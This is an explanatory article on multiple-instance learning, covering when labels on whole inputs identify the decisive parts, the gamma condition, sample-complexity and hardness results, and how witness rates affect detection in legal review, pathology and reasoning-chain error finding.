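# When can we identify which part of an input a model's decision relied on?

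## What does it mean for a decision to rest on part of an input?

Many machine-learning models take a large input and return a single output, such as a diagnosis for a whole tissue slide, an answer drawn from several retrieved passages, or a yes or no for a long document. Someone who has to act on the output may want to know which part of the input it came from. For example, suppose a company that must hand over documents in a lawsuit runs a model over its files. The model flags a ten-passage document as "responsive", meaning that it falls within what the other side asked for. A lawyer reads the document, sees no obvious reason for the flag, and asks which passage led to it.

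*A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) reports that attorneys sometimes see such a model as a "black box" and typically want to know why it picked a given document. (Most of the authors work for Ankura, a consulting firm whose review software includes their method.) It makes sense to ask which part of the document the decision rested on because, according to the paper, reviewers count a document as responsive if even one of its snippets, usually 50 to 200 words long, is responsive. The company then has to hand over the whole document, even if the other nine of its ten passages are irrelevant.

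### Labels on collections

Learning from labels like this, which apply to a collection and leave its members unlabelled, is called multiple-instance learning. The name comes from a problem in drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a target site on a much larger one. Binding depends on shape, and a molecule in solution changes shape quickly as its internal bonds rotate. The experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape it binds in. If it binds, at least one of its shapes must fit the site, and if it doesn't, none of them does.

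They explained the difficulty with a lock. Each member of an office staff carries a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. A locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens the door. The staff hand him their whole key chains but won't point to the right key, and he may not try the keys in the door. He can only compare chains. Chains from people who cannot get into the room help, since he can rule out every key on them.

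In the vocabulary that Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) used, the key chain is a *bag* and each key is an *instance*. The molecule is a bag of shapes, and the lawyer's document is a bag of ten passages. Suppose that each instance i has a hidden label y_i, equal to 1 if it is positive (the key opens the door, the passage is responsive) and 0 if it is not. The bag's label Y then follows from what is usually called the standard assumption, or more descriptively the *OR rule*:

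Y = 1 if y_i = 1 for at least one i, and Y = 0 otherwise.

A positive instance inside a positive bag is a *witness*, a term that Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey of the field, took over from earlier papers. The *witness rate* is the share of instances in positive bags that are witnesses. If every responsive document had ten passages and one responsive passage, the witness rate would be 10 percent. (Usage has shifted since 1997: Dietterich and colleagues call every shape of an active molecule a "positive instance", including the shapes that do not bind.)

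Foulds and Frank point out in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that the OR rule treats the two labels very differently. Ten passages, each responsive or not, allow 1,024 patterns of hidden labels. If the document's label is negative, no passage is responsive, so only one pattern is possible. A positive label leaves the other 1,023. The hidden labels are therefore uncertain only in positive documents, which are the ones the lawyer asks about.

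Dietterich and colleagues tested algorithms on molecules that human judges had classed as smelling of musk or not. One data set had 92 molecules with 476 shapes, about five each. The other had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, about 65 each. Algorithms that gave every shape its molecule's label did very poorly. The best algorithm, which tried to find the shapes responsible, classified 89 percent of molecules correctly. But nobody could check whether it had picked the right shapes, because nobody knew which shapes did the binding or even what the binding site looked like. Partly for this reason, the researchers also built an artificial data set for which they knew the right answer.

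### Relevance and reliance

The lawyer's question may be about *relevance*, meaning which passage makes the document responsive. The answer depends on the text and the terms of the request, and it would be the same if no model existed. Or his question may be about *reliance*, meaning which passage the model's output depends on.

A model can be right even when it relies on a passage other than the relevant one. Suppose that passage 4 discusses the disputed payment, while passage 10 is a footer that the finance department puts on all its emails. Most of the responsive documents used in training came from finance, and the model has learned to react to the footer. It correctly flags the document, but it relies on passage 10 instead of passage 4, so it would also flag finance emails that have nothing to do with the payment.

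*Assessing In-context Learning and Fine-tuning for Topic Classification of German Web Data* (2024) labelled whole German web pages as on or off a topic and gave each chunk its page's label. The resulting classifier marked boilerplate, such as navigation menus and cookie banners, as on topic in 52 cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy, partly by using words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

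Medical images offer a harder test, because researchers can black out the part a doctor would look at. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays. For every condition, networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images that showed only the lungs. Some of this may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the lung outline. This explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, where networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still reached an AUC of 0.74. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5.) A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60. The same test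 gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the eye. Networks trained and tested without the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when the researchers removed a full rectangle around the disc.

A model may rely on the right part of an input but respond to the wrong feature of it. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied models that predict a tumor's molecular markers from images of its tissue. Those markers tend to occur together and alongside other features of the disease, and the models learned the combined signals rather than those of individual markers. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026), the analysis covered 8,221 patients, and accuracy often depended on tumor grade or on related markers.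 Finding the patch of tissue that a model relies on would not show this.

Language models have the same problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) traces part of their high scores to sentence structures that happen to correlate with a subject. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested reliance on irrelevant text directly. He wrote sixty graduate microeconomics problems and made a second version of each, adding a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the correct answer. Across 38 models, accuracy fell from about 59 percent to about 46 percent, and 37 of the 38 did worse. A drop of that size means that many of the answers depended on the added passage even though it was irrelevant. Because this reliance causes errors, it is easier to notice than in the example of the lawyer's footer, where the output is correct.

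Reliance also has a numerical definition, at least for a model's behavior over many inputs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a variable as its expected error when the variable's values come from other, randomly chosen cases, divided by its ordinary expected error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. They emphasize that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different variables, so studying the task alone cannot reveal what a particular model relies on. Perfect accuracy would not reveal it either, because a model that labels every example in a data set correctly may still have learned something other than the true labelling rule (*AttributionLab*, 2023).

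Which of the two the lawyer should want depends on the use, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Each input's contribution was then scored in two ways. In the "true to the model" method, an analyst fixes some inputs and fills in the rest, ignoring how inputs are related in real people. For a linear model, input i then gets the score β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is its coefficient, x_i the person's value and μ_i the average. Body mass index scores zero because its coefficient is zero. In the "true to the data" method, the analyst fills in the rest with values that occur alongside the fixed inputs in real people. Body mass index then gets some of the credit because it correlates with inputs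 that the model does use.

Each kind of score worked better for its own purpose. When loan applicants changed the inputs ranked highest by the model-true scores, their predicted risk of default fell much faster than with the data-true scores. When the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the data-true scores identified more of the 40. A lawyer preparing for trial, like the biologist, wants the passage about the payment, but he needs to know about the footer if he is deciding whether to trust the model with the next million documents.

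### What the investigator can do

How much someone can find out depends on whether they have only labelled bags, can run the trained model on inputs they choose, or can inspect its internals.

An investigator may have only labelled bags, such as a few thousand documents that human reviewers marked as responsive or not. She can look for what the responsive documents share and the others lack. Under suitable conditions, she can identify passage 4 as the one that makes its document responsive, but she still doesn't know whether a particular model relied on it.

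Someone who has data and a model's predictions but cannot query the model cannot get an attribution (a score for each part of the input) that is true to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls such attributions "simply unavailable". She may still get a range for how much the model relies on a variable. Fisher and colleagues were in this position with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. They took a broad class of models that could predict the COMPAS scores fairly well, and computed the least and the most that any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. But the range is sure to contain COMPAS's own reliance only if some model in the class relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS does, and one cannot establish that from the predictions alone.

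Anyone who can run the model can test how each snippet affects its score. Mahoney and colleagues score each snippet alone, and they also score the document with that snippet removed. If D is the score of the whole document and D′ the score without the snippet, the snippet's "complement score" is (D − D′)/D, or zero if removal raises the score. Say the flagged document scores 0.9. Without passage 4 it still scores 0.9, so passage 4 gets zero. Without passage 10, the footer, it scores 0.3, so passage 10 gets 0.67. These runs point to the footer, but somebody has to read it to see that it is irrelevant. Testing the model on altered inputs is also risky, since some of them may be of a kind that never occurs in practice.

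An investigator who can see inside the model may not need to run it again. If the model scores each passage separately and outputs the highest score, she can see which passage produced it. Many other designs mix the passages before the output forms, so access to every number in the model is not enough for her to identify one passage.

So one investigator may come back with passage 4 and another with passage 10, and neither has made a mistake.

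### When one passage is not enough

Many labels do not follow the OR rule assumed so far. Foulds and Frank collected the alternatives and describe several of them as harder versions of the locked door example.

| Rule | A bag is positive when it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OR | at least one instance of a single kind | a picture of a waterfall |
| Presence | at least one instance of each of several kinds | a beach, which needs both sand and water |
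| Threshold | at least a set number of each kind | a traffic jam, which needs many cars |
| Count | a number of each kind between a minimum and a maximum | a door whose jailer turns away anyone with too many keys |
| r of k | instances close to at least r out of k targets | a file with any three of five warning signs |

Among the first four rules, each one after the first includes the rule above it as a special case. The r-of-k rule extends the presence rule in a different way.

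Under most of these rules, it is no longer clear how to label an instance. A patch of sand is not enough to make a picture a beach, since deserts have sand too. Suppose the request in the lawsuit covers only documents that mention both a certain supplier and a payment to an official. If passage 2 names the supplier and passage 8 describes the payment, the document is responsive, but neither passage would be responsive alone. Instances can also be ambiguous in themselves. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that small patches cut from a picture of a zebra can look just like patches from a white tiger, a purse or a marble cake, so calling such a patch "zebra" or "not zebra" has no clear meaning. Mahoney and colleagues observe that a document that belongs to a topic may instead be about that topic from beginning to end. In that case, all ten passages have an equal claim to the topic label.

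## When do labels on whole inputs determine which parts are decisive?

Even when the OR rule holds exactly, the labels on a set of bags may not reveal which instances are positive. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives a counterexample in which every bag contains both a positive instance and a negative one. Every bag is then positive, so the labels can't be used to tell the two types of instance apart. Similarly, if reviewers mark every document in a lawsuit as responsive, their marks don't help the lawyer find the responsive passages.

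Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, describe a case that is harder to notice. A program must learn what a spoon looks like from pictures labelled by whether they contain one, but spoons and forks always appear together in these pictures. The program can still rule out some objects, such as plates, because they appear in both kinds of picture. But the rules "contains a spoon", "contains a fork" and "contains either" give the same answer for every picture. More pictures of this kind would not help the program choose between them, however many there were, while a few pictures of a fork by itself would show that forks are not the target.

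### What negative bags rule out

A learner can rule out anything that appears in a negative bag, just as the locksmith can rule out every key on a chain that doesn't open the supply room. Anything that appears only in positive bags is still a candidate.

Suppose eight of the ten passages in the lawyer's document are greetings, disclaimers and the like, which also occur in documents that reviewers marked as not responsive. That leaves passage 4, about the disputed payment, and passage 10, the finance footer, as possible witnesses. If the footer also appears in a document marked as not responsive, passage 4 must be the witness. Otherwise, the lawyer knows only that at least one of the two is a witness.

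In practice, passages seldom repeat word for word, so a learner needs a rule that recognizes passages of the same kind. It also has to see each kind often enough to find out whether that kind occurs in negative documents. Doran and Ray's theory specifies how often that is.

### The gamma condition

Doran and Ray treat a bag as a probability distribution over instances instead of a list. Their motivating example is a molecule, which passes continuously from shape to shape and spends more time in low-energy shapes, so the shapes that a chemist lists for it are only a sample. A document with ten passages also fits this description if each passage has a probability of one tenth.

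The bags themselves come from some distribution. A function F labels each bag B, and a function f labels each instance x. The OR rule then means that F(B) = 0 exactly when the probability of drawing a positive instance from B is zero.

Now draw a bag at random, note its label, and draw one instance x from it. Doran and Ray define

c(x) = P(F(B) = 1 | x),

which is the probability that the bag is positive, given that x was the instance drawn. If x is a positive instance, c(x) = 1, because such instances occur only in positive bags. For negative instances they add a condition. There must be some constant γ > 0 (gamma) such that

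c(x) ≤ 1 − γ for every negative instance x.

Gamma is thus the lowest probability, across all negative instances, that a drawn occurrence of the instance comes from a negative bag. If 97 out of 100 finance footers come from responsive documents, c(x) for the footer is 0.97 and gamma is at most 0.03. For the fork, c(x) = 1, so gamma is zero. Gamma is also zero in Sabato and Tishby's example, because it has no negative bags.

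When gamma is above zero, bag labels are enough to learn the labels of instances. Suppose that the true rule f belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of instances that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3.) Doran and Ray's Theorem 1 states that a learner can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that mislabels no more than a share ε of instances. The number of draws it needs is at most of the order of

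(1/(εγ)) × (d log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ)),

where each draw is a single instance together with the label of its bag.

The proof treats the bag's label as a noisy label for the instance. A positive instance always gets the correct label, while a negative instance x gets the wrong one with probability c(x), which is at most 1 − γ. Since only negative instances can be mislabeled, the learner can consider only rules that classify every instance from a negative bag as negative, and pick the one that classifies the most instances from positive bags as positive.

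Both parts of the strategy are necessary. Suppose a rule wrongly calls an instance positive in a fraction ε of all draws. Each of those instances had a probability of at least γ of coming from a negative bag, so each draw contradicts the rule with probability at least εγ. We can therefore expect a contradiction within about 1/(εγ) draws, which gives the first factor in the bound. But a rule that calls everything negative would never be contradicted, so the strategy must also favor calling instances positive.

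Blum and Kalai first treated bag labels as one-sided noise in 1998, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*. They showed that any class of rules learnable despite one-sided random noise can also be learned from bags. Their result assumes that every instance in every bag is drawn independently from one distribution, which makes the noise equally strong for every negative instance. For molecules, this would mean that different molecules share the same shapes. Doran and Ray could drop the assumption because Hans Simon had shown in 2012 that learning is still possible when the noise varies between instances, as long as it stays below some limit.

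The labels alone cannot show that gamma is above zero. In the pictures of cutlery, c(x) is 1 for both forks and spoons. A learner that assumed a positive gamma would classify both as positive instances, which would be right if the person were looking for cutlery in general. But the pictures and labels would be the same if the person were not. Someone who knows enough about forks, or about finance footers, has to say whether they ever occur without the thing that matters.

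Wrongly labelling a bag negative does more damage than wrongly labelling one positive. Some positive bags may contain no positive instance. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a notebook in which, because of the lighting, the software merged the notebook with the table. Theorem 1 still holds in such cases, since the mistake only adds to the noise on negative instances. But suppose a reviewer overlooks a responsive passage and marks its document as not responsive. The lopsided strategy rejects every rule that classifies an instance from a negative bag as positive, so a single such oversight can make it reject the true rule.

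### How bag size changes gamma

Gamma is easy to calculate if all instances are independent, as Blum and Kalai assumed. Let p be the share of instances that are positive and r the number of instances in a bag. If a drawn instance is negative, its bag is negative only when the other r − 1 instances are negative too. Therefore

γ = (1 − p)^(r − 1).

For three cases, the table shows gamma and how many times a learner must see a negative instance to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it in a negative bag at least once.

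| Share of positive instances | Bag size | Share of bags that are positive | Gamma | Sightings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 0.39 | 7 |
| 10% | 50 | 99.5% | 0.006 | about 520 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 0.61 | 4 |

When one instance in ten is positive, increasing the bag size from 10 to 50 divides gamma by almost 70. If the learner may mislabel 5 percent of instances, the main term in Theorem 1 grows by a factor of about 140, because gamma also appears inside the logarithm. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound, so a learner may need fewer draws. The bound grows because nearly every bag of 50 is positive, which is close to Sabato and Tishby's counterexample. Large bags don't cause this problem when positive instances are rare, as the last row of the table shows.

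A team can raise gamma by adding negative bags to its training data. In the middle row, only about one bag in 194 is negative. If half were negative, gamma would rise from 0.006 to about 0.53. But the team would have to label about 194 random bags to find each negative one, so it gains little unless it has an easier source of negative bags. Rebalancing also would not help with forks that never appear without spoons.

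Instances in real bags are rarely independent, and this can raise or lower gamma. Doran and Ray tested their theory on a collection of photographs in which the same backgrounds recur behind different objects. Each piece of background therefore appears in both positive and negative pictures, so they expected gamma to be above zero. Gamma is probably lower for legal documents. Greetings and disclaimers appear in all kinds of documents, but a passage that arranges the meeting where the payment was agreed will seldom appear in a document unrelated to the payment. For such a passage, c(x) is close to 1 however short the document is, and a lawyer is more likely to confuse this passage with the real witness than any other.

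### Why ranking is easier than labelling

Sometimes it is enough to rank instances by how likely they are to be witnesses. The function c ranks them perfectly, since it equals 1 for every positive instance and at most 1 − γ for every negative one. A model's score also ranks every positive instance above every negative one if it always differs from c(x) by less than γ/2, because positive instances then score above 1 − γ/2 and negative instances score below it.

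To label the instances, however, one needs a cut-off between 1 − γ and 1, and γ is unknown. A standard classifier predicts the more likely label, which amounts to a cut-off of one half, so it calls a negative instance positive whenever most of its appearances are in positive bags.

Doran and Ray's Theorem 2 shows that, given enough data, a learner can rank instances well, as measured by AUC, by giving every instance the label of its bag and then fitting a model by ordinary training. Ranking is easier here in the sense that ordinary methods can do it, but the theorem does not show that it takes less data. Its bound on the data needed grows with the fourth power of 1/(εγ), much faster than the bound in Theorem 1, and grows further if positive or negative instances are scarce.

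In a simulation, Doran and Ray drew points in a plane from two overlapping clusters and called a point positive if it lay on one side of a line between them. They then changed the label of each negative point to positive with probability 1 − γ. For each value of gamma, they searched for the smallest training set from which a standard linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 in at least half of 100 attempts. The classifier could do this even for small values of gamma, although it needed more and more data. On logarithmic axes, the required amount rose in an almost straight line as gamma fell. (The paper calls this "polylogarithmic" growth, but a straight line on those axes means that the amount grows as a power of 1/γ.)

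But the same classifier's accuracy never exceeded 50.2 percent with gamma at 0.1, however much data it had. Nine out of ten negative points carried a positive label, so the classifier's best prediction for any point was "positive", which was correct for only about half of them.

This may explain why Dietterich and colleagues, who measured accuracy, got such poor results in 1997 from algorithms that gave every shape its molecule's label. In 2016, Doran and Ray compared this naive method with four methods designed for multiple-instance learning, on 45 data sets with known instance labels, which they used only for testing. The naive method had the best average rank of the five by AUC on instances, though its lead over the best specialized method was not statistically significant.

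The average rank doesn't show how badly the naive method did on some data sets, and some of its worst failures were on text. Its AUC was below 0.8 on seven of the twenty data sets made from newsgroup posts, and on one of those seven it was 0.45, which is worse than guessing. MI-SVM, a specialized method, scored at least 0.88 on all seven. The theorem guarantees a good ranking only with enough data, and Doran and Ray had suggested in 2014 that specialized methods might do better when data are limited.

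Even a high AUC may be less useful to the lawyer than it sounds. Suppose a document has one responsive passage and nine others that are typical of irrelevant passages in general. An AUC of 0.95 then guarantees only about a 63 percent chance (0.95 to the ninth power) that the witness outranks all nine. The chance could be lower in practice, because irrelevant passages in responsive documents tend to have a higher c(x) than irrelevant passages elsewhere.

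### Predicting the bag's label takes much less

Sabato and Tishby studied how much data it takes to predict the labels of new bags. They don't try to label instances, and they need no condition like gamma. If the rules for instances have VC dimension d and bags have at most r instances, the resulting rules for bags have a VC dimension of at most

max{16, 2d log₂(2er)},

where e is about 2.718. The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to this number, so it grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. The bound holds for any fixed way of computing a bag's label from the labels of its instances, including the OR rule.

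The proof is a counting argument. A rule's labels for the instances determine its labels for the bags, so a class of rules cannot label m bags in more ways than it can label the rm instances inside them. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label those instances in at most (erm/d)^d ways. To label m bags in every possible way, it would need 2^m different labellings, but 2^m exceeds (erm/d)^d once m is larger than about d log r.

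This bound cannot be improved by much. *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces* (Diochnos, Sloan and Turán, 2012) proves that the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of dimensions times log r for halfspaces, which are rules that divide a space with a flat boundary.

When bags grow from 10 instances to 50, the bound for bag labels rises by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 140 for instance labels in the earlier example with one positive instance in ten.

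Bag labels are easier to learn than instance labels because a program can make many mistakes about instances and still label the bag correctly. A program that confuses forks with spoons will label every picture correctly as long as the two always appear together. In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, a program can achieve perfect accuracy on bags by calling every bag positive.

Doran and Ray show that a guarantee does exist in the other direction, from instances to bags. The share of bags a rule mislabels is at most the share of instances it mislabels multiplied by the size of the largest bag. With ten passages per document, a rule that gets 1 percent of passages wrong gets at most 10 percent of documents wrong.

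### When the computation is too hard

A learner may have enough data to determine the answer and still be unable to compute it in reasonable time. In *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, Auer (1998) describes a theorem he proved with Philip Long and Ashwin Srinivasan about axis-parallel rectangles. These are rules that require each measurement of an instance to fall within a certain range, and Dietterich and colleagues used them for molecules. If an algorithm could learn to label bags with such rules for every distribution of bags, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of measurements, the bag size and the required precision, then the complexity classes RP and NP would be equal. Fast randomized algorithms would then exist for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

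According to Auer, the problem arises because the bags can follow any distribution. It goes away if the instances are independent, and he gives a fast algorithm for that case. The number of bags the algorithm needs is roughly proportional to the bag size and to the square of the number of measurements.

Doran and Ray examined the hardness proof, which takes a problem known to be hard, learning a logical formula from examples, and rewrites it as multiple-instance learning. For the formula "(A and B) or (C and D)", each way of setting A, B, C and D to true or false becomes a bag with one instance for each pair of parentheses. An instance is positive if the expression in its parentheses is true, so the bag is positive exactly when the whole formula is true. In a setting where A and B are true and C is false, the instance for "(C and D)" is negative, but it occurs only alongside the positive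 instance for "(A and B)", so gamma is zero.

Diochnos and colleagues prove that deciding whether any halfspace fits a given set of labelled bags is NP-complete if the bags have three or more instances. In their proof, too, the points whose labels are in doubt appear only in positive bags. The proof turns a logic puzzle into bags. Each true-or-false variable becomes two points on opposite sides of the origin, one for "true" and one for "false". A positive bag with just these two points forces the halfspace to include at least one of them, and a negative bag at the origin prevents it from including both. Each clause of the puzzle then becomes another positive bag, which holds the points that would satisfy the clause. Finding the witnesses in these bags would therefore solve the puzzle.

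Doran and Ray conjecture from cases like these that the hardness of multiple-instance learning in general is related to gamma being zero. This is plausible, but a positive gamma is not enough to make learning fast. Theorem 1 limits the number of examples but not the computing time, and for some classes of rules the lopsided strategy is NP-hard.

A result on a related problem suggests that learning from bag labels can be hard even when the bags contain enough information. In multiple-instance regression, each bag's label is a number that matches the label of one unknown instance in the bag. *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) proves that a model with low error on enough randomly drawn bags will very probably have low error on the instances too, so the bags contain enough information. Yet for linear models, finding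 a solution whose error is below a certain constant is NP-hard, even when each bag has only two instances and a perfect solution exists.

### Bags whose instances depend on each other

Modern systems usually train on whole bags. A neural network scores each instance, a pooling step combines the scores into one output, and training adjusts the network until the output matches the bag's label. Jia, Fang and colleagues (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, 2026) study when the true instance labels are the only best solution to this training problem.

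Jia and colleagues apply their work to mathematical reasoning by language models. They want to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, but the training labels record only whether each chain's final answer was right. They assume that a single wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, which is the OR rule if "positive" means "contains an error". Because steps after an error inherit it, they define an instance as the chain up to a given step, rather than as a single step. These instances are far from independent, since each one contains all the earlier ones and the last one is the whole chain.

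In place of gamma, they have a constant M. Take any set of negative instances that has some chance of occurring. The probability that a bag is positive and contains a member of the set, divided by the probability that it is negative and contains one, must be at most M. With M = 9, at least one in ten of the bags that contain such instances is negative, which is much like a gamma of 0.1. (The conditions are not quite the same, because Doran and Ray count draws of an instance while Jia and colleagues count bags.)

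The other ingredient is the pooling step. If the network gives instance t a score p_t between 0 and 1, the output for the bag is a weighted average of the scores,

Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

Higher scores get more weight. As the constant α approaches zero, the output approaches the highest score, and as α grows it approaches the plain average. Jia and colleagues prove that if the condition on M holds and α is small enough, only the true instance labels minimize the expected training loss, except that instances that never occur can have any label. This holds however the instances in a bag depend on each other.

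The proof corrects a wrong set of scores in two steps. It first raises the score of every positive instance to 1, which reduces the loss because the output increases for positive bags and stays the same for negative ones. It then lowers the score of every negative instance to 0. In negative bags, this removes a false alarm and can greatly reduce the loss. In positive bags, it may lower the output, but only slightly, because the witness already has a score of 1 and most of the weight. The condition on M ensures that the resulting small increases in the loss are not frequent enough to outweigh the large reductions.

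Part of this guarantee is lost if the output is the highest score, although this seems a more direct way to apply the OR rule. Once one witness in a bag scores 1, the other witnesses' scores don't affect the output. For reasoning chains, a network can therefore score every incomplete chain at zero and still predict every bag's label from the finished chain alone. When Jia and colleagues used the highest score, the trained model's scores stayed near zero until the last step of a faulty chain and then jumped. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and later collapsed.

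With the weighted average, a model trained only on labels for whole chains scored 46.0 at finding the first error in reasoning chains from 14 fields, including law and physics. That is fairly close to the 49.5 scored by the same model trained on a label for every step. The score combines accuracy on faulty chains with accuracy on sound ones, and 100 is perfect. The researchers derived the whole-chain labels from the step labels, so the OR rule held by construction.

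They also tested the more dangerous kind of labelling mistake, in which a negative bag contains a positive instance. This happens when a chain reaches the right answer despite containing an error. When they replaced 20 percent of the correct chains in a training set with faulty chains labelled as correct, the score on a separate test fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The one-sided strategy in Doran and Ray's proof cannot tolerate such mistakes, because it assumes that every negative label is correct.

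The theorem does not fully explain these results. It describes the best solution with unlimited data, and training may not find that solution. Its proof also requires α to be below one half. Some experiments met this condition, with values such as 0.2 and 0.03, but the main comparisons with other methods used α = 1.

The condition on M can also fail in mathematics. Suppose a problem is so hard that a language model always goes wrong somewhere after the third step. The first three steps may be correct, but they appear only in chains that end in a wrong answer, so the labels for that problem can't be used to show that those steps are correct. A learner can judge them correctly only by applying what it has learned from easier problems.

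## How does the share of decisive parts affect the search for them?

A responsive document may discuss the disputed payment from beginning to end, or mention it in only one of a thousand passages. Witness rates vary as widely in practice. In one collection of photographs that Carbonneau and colleagues used, the target object took up between 3.1 and 90.6 percent of the segments in a positive picture. Cancer screening can have far lower rates. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Pap smear typically contains 100,000 to 300,000 cells, and that a positive one often has only 10 to 20 malignant cells, a witness rate of about 0.01 percent.

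### When most instances are witnesses

When the witness rate is high, a bag's label is correct for most of its instances. If 90 percent of the passages in responsive documents are responsive, copying each document's label onto all its passages mislabels 10 percent of the passages in responsive documents and none in the others. An ordinary classifier can usually learn well despite that much noise.

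Carbonneau and colleagues tested this on bags they built from data with known instance labels. In one set, each bag held 20 letters of the alphabet, and three of the 26 letters counted as positive. In the other, each bag held 100 simulated particle collisions, and the positive ones produced exotic particles. Once the witness rate passed 50 percent, ordinary classifiers trained by giving each instance its bag's label recognized single instances as well as the best methods designed for multiple-instance learning. Every method did worse at low witness rates.

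### False alarms

Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, and 5 of them are witnesses. A detector flags 95 percent of witnesses and 5 percent of all other patches. On average it flags 4.75 witnesses and 49.75 other patches, so its precision (the share of flagged patches that are witnesses) is about 9 percent. On a slide with 500 witnesses, the same detector flags 475 witnesses and 25 other patches, so its precision is 95 percent.

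The detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent for half of its flags to be correct on the slide with 5 witnesses. A Pap smear with 20 malignant cells among 200,000 is much harder. The detector would flag 19 of the malignant cells along with about 10,000 harmless ones, and its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent for half of its flags to be correct.

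Rare witnesses also make learning harder, but not because they lower gamma. Suppose that half of all bags are positive, all bags are the same size, and negative instances follow the same distribution in positive and negative bags. Gamma is then 1/(2 − w), where w is the witness rate, so it falls only from 0.67 to 0.50 when w falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent.

When the witness rate is lower, the learner has to make fewer errors to be useful. At a witness rate of 0.5 percent, only 0.25 percent of all instances are positive, so a useless rule that calls every instance negative is right 99.75 percent of the time. If we allow one error for every ten positive instances, the permitted error ε falls from 2.5 percent at the higher rate to 0.025 percent at the lower one. The main term in Doran and Ray's bound on the number of draws then grows more than a hundredfold.

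### How averaging hides rare witnesses

Some models decide about a bag by averaging over its instances, which dilutes the witnesses. Suppose that the scores of negative patches have a standard deviation of 1 and that witnesses score 3 higher on average. In a bag of n patches with witness rate w, the witnesses raise the average score by 3w. Random variation in that average has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

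3w√n.

With 1,000 patches and a witness rate of 10 percent, the ratio is about 9.5, and positive bags are easy to recognize. At a witness rate of 0.5 percent, the ratio is about 0.47, and a positive bag has a higher average than a negative bag only about 63 percent of the time. Real positive slides may be even harder to recognize, because the patches on a slide share its staining and scanner. Differences in staining and scanner shift all of a slide's scores together, so averaging doesn't remove them.

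The highest score in a bag distinguishes positive bags from negative ones more reliably. Among 1,000 negative patches it is typically about 3.2, while in a positive bag with five witnesses it is typically a little over 4. If the scores follow bell curves, the positive bag has the higher maximum about 92 percent of the time.

But this advantage depends on how easily witnesses can be told apart from other instances. When Carbonneau and colleagues set the witness rate at 5 to 10 percent, the best method by far for labelling bags of letters was MI-SVM, which represents each positive bag by its most positive instance. On the particle collisions, two methods that compare whole bags did better, one of which uses averaging. This is probably because a single collision is hard to classify. If witnesses score only slightly higher than other instances, the highest score in a bag will usually belong to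 a negative instance, so the average is a better guide.

### Experiments with falling witness rates

In *Multiple Instance Learning via Iterative Self-Paced Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) varied the witness rate in Camelyon16, a set of 400 lymph-node slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. They cut each slide into about 625 tiles. Outlines of the tumors showed which tiles were witnesses. The original witness rate was 10.9 percent, and they raised it by deleting healthy tiles at random and lowered it by deleting tumor tiles.

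The study that introduced ItS2CLR compared several ways of improving a network that had first learned to describe tiles without labels. One was ordinary training on tile labels that the model had guessed itself. ItS2CLR starts with the model's most confident guesses and gradually adds the rest. A network trained on the true tile labels served as a comparison. The table gives the AUC for telling slides with cancer from slides without.

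| Witness rate | No further training | Guessed labels | ItS2CLR | True tile labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 0.945 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.991 |
| 10.9% | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| 4.1% | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.860 | 0.880 |

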